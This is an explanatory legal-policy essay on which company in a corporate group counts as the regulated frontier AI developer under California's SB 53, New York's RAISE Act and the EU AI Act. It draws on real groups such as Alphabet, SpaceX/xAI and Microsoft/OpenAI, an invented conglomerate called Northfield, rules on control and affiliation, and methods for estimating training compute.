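# Defining the regulated entity when frontier AI is built inside a conglomerate

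## Frontier AI developers inside larger corporate groups

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, able to answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. Its developer trains it by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations over text, images and other data while adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine what it produces. The number of operations is called training compute. Developers can estimate it before anyone has used the model, which is partly why many laws use it to set the threshold for regulation, often at 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros).

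Few companies can pay for training on that scale. Some, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, do little besides AI. Others belong to groups that earn most of their money from advertising, cloud computing or online shopping. Several US states and the European Union now place duties on frontier developers, mainly to write and publish a safety plan, to assess and reduce the risks of their models, and to report serious incidents. Those duties must fall on a specific entity, and the names "Google" and "Meta" are too imprecise to identify it.

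### Companies, groups and their accounts

A legal entity is a person or company that can hold duties, own property, sign contracts, be fined and be sued. A brand is not a legal entity, and a laboratory or division usually isn't either. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is the US government body that tests AI models. In 2026 it made agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their new models before release, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS. Google DeepMind is a research unit, Microsoft is a listed parent company, and xAI is a company that now belongs to a rocket maker. These differences hardly matter for a testing agreement that both sides want, but they matter a good deal for a statute with fines.

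A subsidiary is a company that another company, its parent, controls, normally by holding more than half of the votes. Together they form a group. Courts mostly treat each member as a separate person, so a parent does not owe its subsidiary's debts merely because it owns the shares. Consolidated accounts, however, present the group as one company by adding up every member's revenue and costs and removing transactions between members. If a group's AI subsidiary sells its model only to sister companies, the subsidiary's own accounts may show large sales while the consolidated accounts show none.

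One model can easily involve four or five companies in the same group. One subsidiary may employ the researchers while another owns the chips, a third holds the patents and the weights, and a fourth signs up customers. Groups split their operations this way for reasons unrelated to AI law, such as tax, limits on liability, lenders who want the chips as security, or an old acquisition whose paperwork the group never put in order.

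### Real structures in late 2026

Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, was formed in 2023 when Alphabet merged DeepMind Technologies, a London company that Google bought in 2014, with Google Brain, a research team inside Google. In its annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*), Alphabet describes its frontier-model research as centralised and reports its cost under "Alphabet-level activities", separately from its business segments. That category also covers philanthropy and shared finance, personnel and legal costs, including some fines. Its operating loss, which rose from $10.5 billion in 2024 to $16.8 billion in 2025, is therefore a poor measure of what Gemini cost.

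Alphabet's segment accounts have no revenue line for Gemini, whose revenue is included in the totals for two segments. Google Cloud, with total revenue of $58.7 billion, sells the models to businesses. Google Services, with $342.7 billion, sells consumer subscriptions that include them and builds them into Search, where advertisers pay. Consolidation removes any charge that one Alphabet company makes to another for computing. The filing uses "we" to mean Alphabet Inc. and its subsidiaries together, which suits investors but does not help identify which company trained the model.

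The ownership of xAI, which develops the Grok models, has changed twice in a year. Elon Musk controlled xAI, the social network X and the rocket company SpaceX. xAI bought X's holding company in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI with effect from 2 February 2026. The parties to SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026) include Space Exploration Technologies Corp., a Texas corporation; X.AI Holdings Corp., a Nevada corporation; and K2 Merger Sub Inc., a wholly owned SpaceX subsidiary. By June, in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public share offering, SpaceX was using "xAI" to mean X.AI Holdings LLC and its subsidiaries. A regulator whose January order named the Nevada corporation would have had to work out, five months later, which entity the order now applied to.

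Two companies are affiliates when one controls the other or the same person controls both. SpaceX and xAI were affiliates even before they merged because Musk controlled both, so SpaceX restated its earlier accounts as though it had owned xAI and X all along. Its 2025 revenue, $18.67 billion according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026), therefore includes a social network and an AI laboratory that it did not own that year. Musk held 85.1% of the votes when SpaceX filed for the share sale, and the shares have traded since 12 June, according to SpaceX's *Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026).

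SpaceX's AI segment, which the prospectus defines as computing capacity, Grok and X, has since been renamed "Super Intelligence". In the third quarter of 2026 it brought in $7.56 billion of the group's $14.6 billion in revenue, as Gerut (2026) reported in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*. Satellite internet and related services brought in $5.25 billion and the space business $1.77 billion. A good part of the AI revenue appears to be rent, because Anthropic and Google both lease computing capacity from SpaceX. Axios put Anthropic's contract alone at $1.25 billion a month. If Anthropic paid that rate for the whole quarter, $3.75 billion, or about half of the segment's revenue, came from leasing computing capacity to a competitor of Grok.

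Ownership of the hardware is even less clear. Subsidiaries of Valor Equity Partners, the investment firm of SpaceX director Antonio Gracias, entered into three leases for AI infrastructure linked to xAI. The leases total about $20.2 billion, and SpaceX or its affiliates guarantee all of them, according to the broadcaster KFGO. SpaceX warned investors that its xAI subsidiary faces risk under the EU's AI Act and the frontier AI laws of California and New York, the regulatory news service MLex (2026) reported. Regulators are not bound by SpaceX's view of where the risk lies.

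Meta Superintelligence Labs, Microsoft AI and Amazon AGI are internal divisions of larger companies, so a law cannot simply address the laboratory. Meta also shows how intellectual property can pass through more than one company. Users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland license Llama, its family of downloadable models, from Meta Platforms Ireland Limited, and everyone else licenses it from Meta Platforms, Inc. Microsoft builds its own models and also held a minority stake of about 27% in OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. Amazon, which also runs retail and logistics businesses, develops the Nova models and sells them through its cloud subsidiary, Amazon Web Services. That subsidiary also rents computing to Anthropic, in which Amazon has invested billions of dollars.

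The Chinese developer DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades shares by algorithm. Liang Wenfeng, who co-founded High-Flyer, started DeepSeek in 2023 with the fund's money and chips it had bought for its own research. According to Chinese company records from early 2025, Liang held most of DeepSeek's shares through holding vehicles. That would make DeepSeek and High-Flyer affiliates under one controller, although people often call DeepSeek a subsidiary of the fund. A law that covered only a developer and its parent might therefore miss High-Flyer.

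OpenAI and Anthropic look simple by comparison, though neither is a single company. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group PBC, whose subsidiaries deal with customers; an Irish subsidiary serves users in Europe. OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to profit. Anthropic has the same legal form, and a trust with no financial stake in the company elects part of its board. Nearly all the revenue of both groups comes from AI, so it makes little difference whether a legislator uses group revenue or AI revenue. At Alphabet, the choice could change the figure by hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI and Anthropic do depend on outside companies for computing, as Anthropic's contract with SpaceX shows, whereas a conglomerate can supply its own.

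### Northfield, an invented group

Real corporate groups disclose too few figures to test a legal definition on them in detail, so this section uses an invented conglomerate, Northfield, whose figures can all be specified. A conglomerate is a group whose companies work in several unrelated lines of business. Northfield earns most of its revenue from retail, logistics and insurance, and two of its subsidiaries, Northfield Research and Northfield Cloud, built a frontier model together.

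| Part of the group | Role in AI | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| Whole group | Owns everything below | Revenue of $80 billion; AI spending of $2.5 billion over three years |
| Northfield Research | Trained the model, using 2 × 10^26 operations | Spent $700 million on AI last year; sold $60 million of AI services outside the group |
| Northfield Cloud | Spent money on the same training; rents AI data centres to outsiders | Spent $500 million on the training; earned $400 million in rent |
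| Insurance and logistics units | Use the model internally | No AI sales |

Northfield Cloud's $500 million is separate from Northfield Research's $700 million. The $60 million that Northfield Research earned from outsiders is less than a thousandth of the group's revenue. The insurance and logistics units may be the model's heaviest users, but any payments they make to Northfield Research for it are eliminated from the group's consolidated accounts.

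### Four questions for a legislator

The word "developer" in a statute can serve several purposes at once, and a drafter can easily settle one question by accident while addressing another. At Northfield, different entities fit those purposes.

A law's trigger is the fact that must be true before anyone has obligations under it. Northfield's training run is twice the common threshold of 10^26 operations. A legislator could also base the trigger on the group's $80 billion in revenue or its $60 million in AI sales, which would lead to very different conclusions about whether the law applies.

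The regulated entity is the legal entity that takes on the duties once the trigger is met. Here it could be Northfield Research, which trained the model, Northfield Cloud, which paid for a large share of the work, or the parent company, which controls both budgets. If the law names only Northfield Research, the group could in principle move the researchers and the weights to a new subsidiary that the law does not name. If it names the parent, the people answerable for the safety plan may be directors whose work is running shops and warehouses.

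A frontier AI law has to settle how much of a corporate group its duties cover. Suppose the weights sit on Northfield Cloud's servers and the first serious incident happens in the insurance unit, where the model has been handling claims. A duty to secure the weights does little good if it binds only Northfield Research, and whoever must report incidents needs information from the insurance unit. But nobody drafting such a law wants to supervise unrelated businesses, such as Northfield's delivery vans. Financial regulators have faced this problem before, for example when they designated GE Capital, the lending arm of the manufacturer General Electric, for supervision.

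If a law caps fines at 1% of annual revenue, the maximum fine depends on whose revenue counts. Based on the whole group's revenue, Northfield's maximum fine is $800 million. Based on Northfield Research's outside sales, it is $600,000, less than the firm spends on AI in eight hours. Legislators can make this choice separately from the others, so they can put every duty on Northfield Research alone and still base the fine on the group's revenue.

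### The candidate definitions

Four kinds of definition are on offer, and legislators sometimes combine them.

- A compute threshold covers whoever trains a model with more than a set number of operations, 10^26 in several US state laws and 10^25 for the heaviest duties in the EU's AI Act.
- A size test covers a company whose revenue or spending passes a set amount, whether the law counts group revenue, AI revenue or AI spending; California's SB 53 adds a revenue test to its compute threshold, and a Michigan bill counts the money that a developer spends on computing.
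- An activity test attaches duties to what a company does, such as training a model or renting out the computing clusters for it, whoever the company is and whatever else it sells.
- Designation leaves the matter to a public authority, which decides that a named firm, service or model falls under the regime, as the European AI Office can do, in CSIS's account, with a model below the EU's compute threshold.

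## Which company in the group is the developer

Under any of these definitions, some legal entity has to carry the duties. US state laws usually call it the "developer", and the EU's AI Act calls it the "provider". In a group like Northfield, the two terms can apply to different companies.

### The person who trained the model

SB 53, California's frontier AI law, took effect in January 2026. It defines a "frontier developer", as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, as a person (which can be a company) that has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. The same person must also have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations of computing power to train the model.

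At Northfield, the developer seems to be Northfield Research, whose engineers ran the training. But "initiated" is vague, and if the parent company's board approved the run and its budget, the parent arguably initiated it. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a comparable case about a polluted chemical plant, the US Supreme Court held that a parent is not liable for a subsidiary's pollution merely because it controls the subsidiary, but is liable if the parent itself ran the operations that dealt with the waste. By that reasoning, approving a budget would probably not make Northfield's parent a developer, but it might well be one if a parent company executive chose the model's size and ordered the run to start. The analogy is loose, because the pollution statute determines who pays for a clean-up, while SB 53 is about who must write a safety plan.

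Northfield Cloud is harder to place. If it merely supplied the machines, Northfield Research was the company that "used" the computing power. But if each company ran half of the training, which took 2 × 10^26 operations in total, each used exactly 10^26, and a frontier model needs more than that. Read literally, SB 53 would then leave Northfield with a frontier model but no frontier developer. A Californian judge would surely try to avoid this result, perhaps by treating one sister company's work as work for the other. The text gives little support for that reading, because it adds up the revenue of related companies but not their computing power.

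Two unrelated firms that train a model together face the same difficulty. If one contributes 1.2 × 10^26 operations and the other 0.8 × 10^26, only the larger contributor is a frontier developer, even if both keep a copy of the weights.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* reuses most of California's wording but adds that a "person" can be a joint venture or any "group of persons acting in concert". Northfield's two subsidiaries would together count as one person, and so would the two unrelated firms. This closes the gap in the legal definition, but a group acting in concert may have no office, bank account or person with authority to sign its filings. The attorney general could presumably pursue any member, and the members would then dispute which of them should have filed.

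### The provider under the EU's AI Act

A company can be a provider without training anything. Under Article 3(3) of the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. The European Commission (2025) explained how it reads this in *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, using four examples with imaginary actors:

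- Actor A develops a model and places it on the market, so A is the provider.
- Actor B develops a model on A's behalf and A places it on the market. A is the provider.
- A develops a model and uploads it to an online repository that C hosts. A is still the provider.
- Several organisations develop a model for a consortium, which places it on the market. Usually the consortium's coordinator is the provider, though the consortium itself might be, and the Commission will look at each case.

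The guidelines do not bind the courts, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, and it has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

None of the four examples involves two actors with the same owner, which makes them hard to apply to Northfield. If Northfield Research sells the model in Europe under its own name, it is the provider. But if the group sets up Northfield AI Sales to sign up European customers and put its own brand on the model, Northfield Research is developing the model on its sister company's behalf, as B does for A. Northfield AI Sales is then the provider, even though it employs no researchers. The same reorganisation would not change which company is the developer under SB 53, because the sales company did not train the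 model. If the brand is "Northfield", a trademark that the parent company presumably owns, the parent could also be the provider.

A contract can also change which company is the provider. Ordinarily, a developer that supplies a model outside Europe becomes its provider once a customer builds it into a product for the EU market. But if the developer has ruled out EU use "in a clear and unequivocal way", the customer becomes the provider instead. This is reasonable between unrelated companies, since a developer that refuses to serve Europe should not be responsible for a customer that sells there anyway. Inside a group, however, one lawyer can write both sides of the contract. Northfield Research could license the model to the insurance unit with Europe excluded, and the insurance unit could use it in claims software that it sells in Dublin. The duty to assess systemic risk would then fall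 on an insurer that has never seen the training data. The Commission would have good reason to ignore an exclusion that the common owner never meant to enforce, although the guidelines' wording does not require it to.

Placing a model on the EU market means making it available there for the first time. So if two firms train a model together without a consortium and both sell it there, the firm that launches first seems to be the provider, and the one that launches a month later may not be, even though both trained it.

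### After a sale

Companies also acquire developers, as happened with xAI. For example, a hypothetical laboratory, Calder, trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and earned $50 million last year, and Northfield decides to buy it.

If Northfield buys the shares, Calder remains the same legal person and the same frontier developer. Calder's own sales are below the $500 million of revenue at which SB 53's heavier duties begin, but the law also counts related companies' revenue, so Northfield's $80 billion puts Calder far above the threshold. The timing is less clear. The threshold applies to revenue in the preceding calendar year, and the definition does not specify whether a company that joined the group in June counts as part of it for the previous year.

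If Calder merges into Northfield Research, the surviving company inherits Calder's obligations under ordinary state merger law, and probably its status as a developer.

If Northfield buys only the weights, it isn't the model's developer, because it did not train the model or initiate its training. Calder is still the developer, but it now has some cash and no model, and it cannot secure weights on somebody else's servers. Courts sometimes hold a buyer of assets liable for the seller's debts, mainly when the buyer is the old business under a new name or the sale was in effect a merger. They developed those exceptions for unpaid creditors, and applying them to a future safety plan would be new.

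A buyer that develops the model further may become a provider itself. The Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For Calder's model, that third is 10^26 operations. If the modifier cannot know or estimate the original figure, and the original model is in the systemic-risk class, the Commission uses a third of 10^25 instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The threshold for modifying Calder's model is therefore about thirty times lower for a company that cannot know or estimate its training compute.

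Fixed thresholds miss inexpensive modifications that matter. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer made this point in *Global AI Governance*, before the guidelines existed, about a proposed California law that would have counted anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning as a developer. They argued that such a threshold gives companies certainty, but that someone can change a model's risks by removing its safety layers without spending much. Their objection applies equally to the one-third criterion. The Commission left itself some room by making the criterion indicative, and it concedes that few modifications currently meet it.

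Licence-and-hire deals are the hardest transfers to fit into these definitions. In these deals, a large company hires a start-up's leading researchers and licenses its technology, but does not buy the start-up. Microsoft did this with Inflection and Google with Character.AI, both in 2024, and Nvidia later reached a similar agreement with the chip designer Groq. Competition authorities have disagreed about whether such deals are acquisitions. *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure* (Vaithyanathan, 2026) reports that the UK authority reviewed Microsoft's deal with Inflection and cleared it on the merits. Brazil found that Google's deal with Character.AI fell outside merger law, but ordered a review of Microsoft's deal with Inflection because it considered that deal the same in economic substance as a conventional acquisition.

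Under a statute like SB 53, the start-up remains the developer of any frontier model it trained. The company that hired its team has no developer duties for that model until it trains one of its own or, perhaps, modifies the old one. The start-up must therefore report critical safety incidents even though the people best able to recognise them work elsewhere. Legislators could fix this problem, and the one created by the sale of weights, by extending the definition of developer to anyone who controls a frontier model's weights. The Commission already treats control of the weights as an important factor in deciding who carried out a modification, for example when a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's interface.

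### What counts as control

SB 53 defines an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with a specified person", whether directly or through intermediaries. The phrase closely follows US securities rules, which also define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies through votes, by contract or otherwise. Neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act defines control. A court would probably borrow the securities definition, but other branches of US law have their own definitions.

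Banking law has the most elaborate version. Under the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956, a company controls another if it holds 25% or more of any class of voting shares, or controls the election of most of the board. It also has control if the Federal Reserve finds that it exercises a "controlling influence" over management or policies. Below 5% of the votes, the law presumes that there is no control. For decades the Federal Reserve handled most cases between 5% and 25% through private discussion and letters, which investors found hard to predict. In 2020 it adopted a rule that sets out when it will presume control:

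- An investor with 5% of the votes is presumed to have control if its business with the company makes up 10% or more of the company's revenue or expenses.
- At 10% of the votes, the limit on business falls to 5% of revenue or expenses, and at 15% of the votes it falls to 2%.
- An investor with a third or more of the company's total equity is presumed to have control even if most of its shares carry no votes.

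Companies can contest each presumption.

Tax law is much narrower. The rules on pensions and other employee benefits treat a parent and its subsidiary as a single employer when the parent owns at least 80% of the votes or value. Companies with the same owners count as one employer only if five or fewer people together own at least 80% of each company and those people's overlapping stakes come to more than half. These rules are meant to stop an owner from keeping the managers and a generous pension plan in one company and the rest of the staff in another. For the research tax credit, Congress lowered the threshold for parents and subsidiaries to more than 50%.

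A company usually consolidates a business in its accounts when it holds a majority of the votes. US accounting rules also require it to consolidate some businesses without a majority, when their shareholders lack real power and the company both directs the activities that matter most to the business and stands to gain or lose significantly from it. An investor with significant influence but not control, often with 20% to 50% of the votes, reports its share of the business's profit or loss but not its revenue.

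| Case | Banking law | Employee benefit rules | Consolidated accounts | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northfield holds 30% of a lab's votes | Control | Separate employers | Normally separate | Unclear |
| Two firms each own 50% of a joint training company | Both have control | Separate employers | Normally separate from both | Unclear |
| One founder owns 60% of a lab and 70% of a hedge fund | No holding company, because the founder is an individual | Separate employers | Separate accounts | Affiliates |

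SB 53's vague phrase "under common control" is useful in the founder's case because it covers both of the founder's companies without any additional rule. Individuals don't publish consolidated accounts, and the holding company statute applies to companies, although a separate banking rule on loans between a bank and its affiliates does consider common shareholders.

A broad definition of affiliate works for SB 53 because the law uses affiliates only to add up revenue. A laboratory that can afford 10^26 operations and has a rich 30% shareholder can afford to write a safety plan. A law that made affiliates carry out the developer's duties, or pay each other's fines, would need a stricter test, because a 30% shareholder usually cannot order a laboratory to do anything.

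### Minority stakes and shared founders

The answer for Microsoft's stake in OpenAI differs under almost every test. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority found that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI's commercial policy, as Vaithyanathan recounts. This influence came from Microsoft's investment, its informal access to governance, its role as exclusive supplier of computing, and its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology. The authority nonetheless decided that this fell short of de facto control. It gave particular weight to OpenAI's new sources of funding and to a renegotiated contract that left Microsoft with only a right of first refusal on new computing capacity. Microsoft gave up that right in October 2025 but kept its stake of about 27%.

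A bank regulator would find that Microsoft controls OpenAI from its 27% stake alone, if the shares carry ordinary votes. If Microsoft held only 24%, the Federal Reserve would almost certainly still presume control, because Microsoft's business with OpenAI would exceed 2% of OpenAI's expenses. Microsoft's accountants, however, treat it as an investor with significant influence, so Microsoft does not include OpenAI's revenue in its own. A Californian court would probably apply the ordinary meaning of control, under which the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI because it appoints the board.

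Amazon and Google each own part of Anthropic and rent it computing. Court documents from early 2025 put Google's stake at 14%, without votes or a board seat, and Amazon has also taken non-voting shares. Under the banking rule, probably neither company would count as controlling Anthropic. The rule's presumptions of control based on business relationships begin at 5% of the votes, so a laboratory could buy nearly all of its computing from a non-voting shareholder without triggering them. This assumes the investor cannot convert its shares into voting ones, because the Federal Reserve would treat convertible shares as already converted.

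These disagreements have no practical effect under SB 53, because OpenAI and Anthropic each have more than $500 million in revenue without counting their investors' revenue. They would matter under a law that capped fines at a share of affiliates' revenue. Microsoft's revenue was about $282 billion in its 2025 financial year, so a 1% cap would rise by $2.8 billion if Microsoft counted as OpenAI's affiliate.

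Vaithyanathan would like competition authorities to be able to intervene before a laboratory becomes dependent on a few suppliers of money and chips, but accepts that a standard broad enough to allow this would also catch ordinary investment. Safety legislators have less reason to take on that problem, because OpenAI can write its own safety plan, which Microsoft could not do for it. As a cloud company, Microsoft can secure the machines and notice a large training run, and legislators can impose duties on companies that rent out computing whether or not they own shares in the customer.

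Companies with a shared founder can be affiliates if that person controls both. In January 2026, SB 53 was in force and SpaceX did not yet own xAI, but Elon Musk controlled both companies. SpaceX's billions in revenue therefore counted towards xAI's total, and xAI's own sales hardly mattered. High-Flyer's revenue would likewise count towards DeepSeek's total if Liang Wenfeng controls both.

Tesla, the car maker that Musk runs, is a harder case. In 2024 a Delaware judge found that Musk had controlled Tesla in the negotiations over his own pay, though he held only 21.9% of the votes. The state's supreme court restored the pay package in December 2025 without deciding whether he had control. If a California court applied the judge's reasoning beyond the pay negotiations, Tesla and xAI would be affiliates, and Tesla's revenue would count too. SB 53 neither requires nor excludes that reading.

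### Splitting the spending

A group that can choose which of its companies is the developer can also try to arrange that none of them is. Financial tests are the most vulnerable to this. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that frontier AI law should apply to large developers as organisations, not to individual models. Its sample clause covers an "individual or entity" that spent more than $1 billion on general AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The paper acknowledges that a company might divide the spending among several legal entities so that none of them reaches $1 billion.

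Northfield falls outside the clause without any deliberate avoidance. If Northfield Research's $700 million and Northfield Cloud's $500 million fell in the same calendar year, the group spent $1.2 billion, but neither entity exceeded the threshold. The clause is only an illustration, and the paper elsewhere allows for "closely related groups of entities". Still, the example shows how easily applying a threshold to each "entity" separately can defeat a law's purpose.

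Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators have long dealt with attempts at evasion, and they list four techniques. They add that evasion would be particularly obvious here because very few companies can credibly claim to be at the frontier.

Under veil piercing, the best-known doctrine, a court disregards the separation between a company and its owner and makes the owner pay the company's debts. The owner must have dominated the company and abused the separation to commit a fraud or a similar wrong. Typical evidence includes emptying a subsidiary of money and mixing its accounts with the owner's. The doctrine would work badly here because it applies after a harm, when somebody is suing for money, whereas a frontier AI law must identify in advance who has to publish a safety plan. It also requires abuse, and Northfield has a data-centre company for the same ordinary reasons as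 other groups.

Substantive consolidation is a bankruptcy remedy in which a court pools the assets and debts of related companies and pays their creditors from the common fund. US courts use it sparingly, usually when the companies did not operate as separate entities or mixed their affairs so thoroughly that nobody can separate them. A regulator could not invoke it against a solvent conglomerate, but its reasoning could still help when nobody can tell which company's AI spending is which.

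The integrated enterprise test comes much closer to the problem. Labour regulators and courts use it to decide whether several companies are really one employer. They look at four factors:

- whether the companies' operations depend on each other
- whether they share managers
- whether one office controls labour relations for all of them
- whether they have common ownership or financial control

Many courts have applied the test to employment discrimination law, which covers only employers with at least 15 workers, to decide whether to add companies together to reach a statutory minimum. Northfield raises the same question. If the test considered control over training decisions instead of control over labour relations, Northfield Research and Northfield Cloud would probably count as one enterprise.

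But the courts do not agree on the test. In *Papa v. Katy Industries* (1999), the federal appeals court in Chicago refused to use the four factors to add up the workers of small affiliated companies. It would combine them only if a court could pierce the corporate veil, the owner had split the business to stay under the minimum number of workers, or the parent had directed the unlawful act. Under this approach, a developer that split up its AI spending to avoid the law would still be covered, but Northfield would not be, because it never split anything for that purpose.

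The common control tests of banking law are the best of the four models, mainly because Congress and the Federal Reserve wrote them down in advance. A company can work out before it invests whether it would have control, and nobody has to prove a motive. Ball and Ramakrishnan are right that a frontier developer would struggle to hide such a scheme, but a regulator that spots one still needs a rule against it. The simplest remedy is to make the spending clause cover a developer "together with its affiliates", as California's revenue clause does, and then to define control.

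Even this would miss contributions from outside the group. Suppose a laboratory spends $900 million and an investor with 15% of its votes supplies another $600 million worth of free computing. The investor may not be an affiliate, in which case the laboratory's total stays under $1 billion. Counting what others spend on the developer's behalf would include the free computing. The Commission's guidelines already use similar wording for development work, treating further work on a model by the provider, or on its behalf, as part of the same model's lifecycle.

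### What New York asks about ownership

New York will be the first of these regulators to collect ownership information on a form. The governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The state's Department of Financial Services has since opened registration, and large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

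Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a developer must file its identity, every name it does business under, its addresses and three contacts. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the developer must also list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it or did so in the past five years. If the ultimate parent is publicly traded, the list covers only owners of 50% or more. The developer must renew the filing every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model is transferred or the information changes materially.

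Microsoft belongs on OpenAI's list as long as OpenAI remains private. Google belongs on a private Anthropic's list too, if non-voting shares count as an "interest", which the section does not define. The same doubt applies to SpaceX, because the 85.1% Musk held before the share sale was a share of the votes, which can be much larger than a share of the company's value. The form would have named every holder of 5% while SpaceX was private, but after the listing it may name only one person or nobody.

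For a conglomerate, the larger gap is that the only group companies a developer must name on the form are its owners. Northfield Research would name its parent company but not Northfield Cloud, which helped to pay for the model, because Northfield Cloud is a sister company and owns no part of Northfield Research. The developer also does not have to disclose its cloud contracts or technology licences. The department can require further information on the form, so it could close this gap without new legislation by requiring a group chart that shows which company employs the researchers, which owns the chips and which holds the weights.

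Only a large frontier developer has to file a disclosure, but the daily penalty applies to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a large frontier model in the state without a current one. The department might therefore be able to penalize a company that bought the weights and never trained anything, such as Northfield after buying Calder's model, though the buyer could fairly argue that it had no duty to file. The penalty is $1,000 a day, which is less than Northfield's revenue in half a second.

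## Compute thresholds

Under a compute threshold, whether the law applies depends only on the number of operations that went into the model. Northfield can change which of its companies is the EU provider by moving a trademark or rewriting a contract between two subsidiaries, but neither step changes that number.

### Estimating training compute

No meter in a data centre records the total, so developers estimate it. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes two methods. The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

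training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the average share of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Suppose Northfield trained its model on 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 94 days, or 8.12 million seconds. In its own worked example, the Commission assumes that an H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second at its peak and that utilisation is 50%. On those assumptions:

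50,000 × 8.12 million × 989 trillion × 0.5 ≈ 2 × 10^26 operations

The same machines would pass 10^25 in less than five days and 10^26 in 47 days.

Outsiders can often find out roughly how many chips a company has and how long a run lasted, but only the operator knows the utilisation. On the same chips, a 50-day run comes to 1.07 × 10^26 operations at 50% utilisation and 0.96 × 10^26 at 45%, so a small difference in utilisation can decide whether a run crosses a 10^26 threshold.

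The other method starts from the model's design. For standard large language models, training compute is about 6 × P × D, where P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) that the model processes in training. A model with a trillion weights and 33 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 2 × 10^26 operations. The formula applies to dense models, which use every weight on every token. It gives too high a figure for the many newer models that use only some of their weights at a time.

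The European Commission accepts any method of estimating compute, provided that the developer documents its assumptions and believes the true figure is within 30% of the one it reports. A developer could therefore report 8 × 10^24 in good faith when the true figure was 1.04 × 10^25, just above the EU's threshold. California's SB 53 specifies neither a method nor a margin of error.

SB 53 specifies some of the work that counts toward the threshold. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, selected set of examples, and in reinforcement learning the developer rewards the model for good answers. A model can therefore become a frontier model after its release. If Northfield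 trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and added 1.5 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning a year later, the update would take the model past the threshold. The Illinois law also counts material modifications, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

### The lines at 10^25 and 10^26

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, if it took more than 10^25 operations to train. Its provider then has the heavier duties for models with systemic risk. The European Commission's online copy of the provision, *Article 51*, still had the 10^25 figure on 27 July 2026, although the EU had by then amended other parts of the Act.

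A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or of learning that it will. Companies reserve computing capacity long before they use it, so under the guidelines, a provider should estimate its total compute before the main training run begins. Northfield, at twenty times the threshold, would have to notify the Commission before it started training.

The European Commission's *Article 52* also lets the provider use the notification to contest the presumption by arguing that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the guidelines suggest that it submit actual or forecast benchmark scores and details such as the model's size and training techniques. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced models of the day, so a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 operations has a better case in 2026 than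 it would have had in 2023. Northfield would have a poor case, because the Commission considers how far a model exceeds the threshold. The Commission also rejects the argument that good safeguards justify an exemption.

A provider must comply with the heavier duties while the Commission considers its arguments. If the Commission accepts the arguments, those duties end on the day it tells the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

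The American threshold is ten times higher and simpler. California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes, and none of them lets a developer rebut the classification. The figure comes from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that the order also contained a fuller definition, based on dangerous abilities such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, and used 10^26 as a placeholder until the Commerce Department could write detailed technical conditions. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the states kept the figure.

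### The case for counting operations

For models of the same general type, more training compute reliably brings more capability. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo 2025) describes how a model's errors in predicting text fall steadily as developers add compute and data, so developers can roughly forecast its performance from those inputs. If that pattern holds, new and possibly dangerous abilities should appear first in the models trained with the most compute.

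Before training begins, a developer knows roughly how much compute it will take, and a regulator can check that figure against chip purchases, electricity bills and cloud invoices. A capability test requires a model that is at least partly trained.

The cost of training keeps small firms below the threshold. If an H100 rents for two dollars an hour, passing 10^26 operations would cost about $112 million, and Northfield's whole run about $226 million, so few developers could cross the threshold by accident. Toner and Fist, who ran workshops on frontier AI rules for two Washington research centres in 2023, saw a high threshold as good for competition because it automatically exempts smaller developers.

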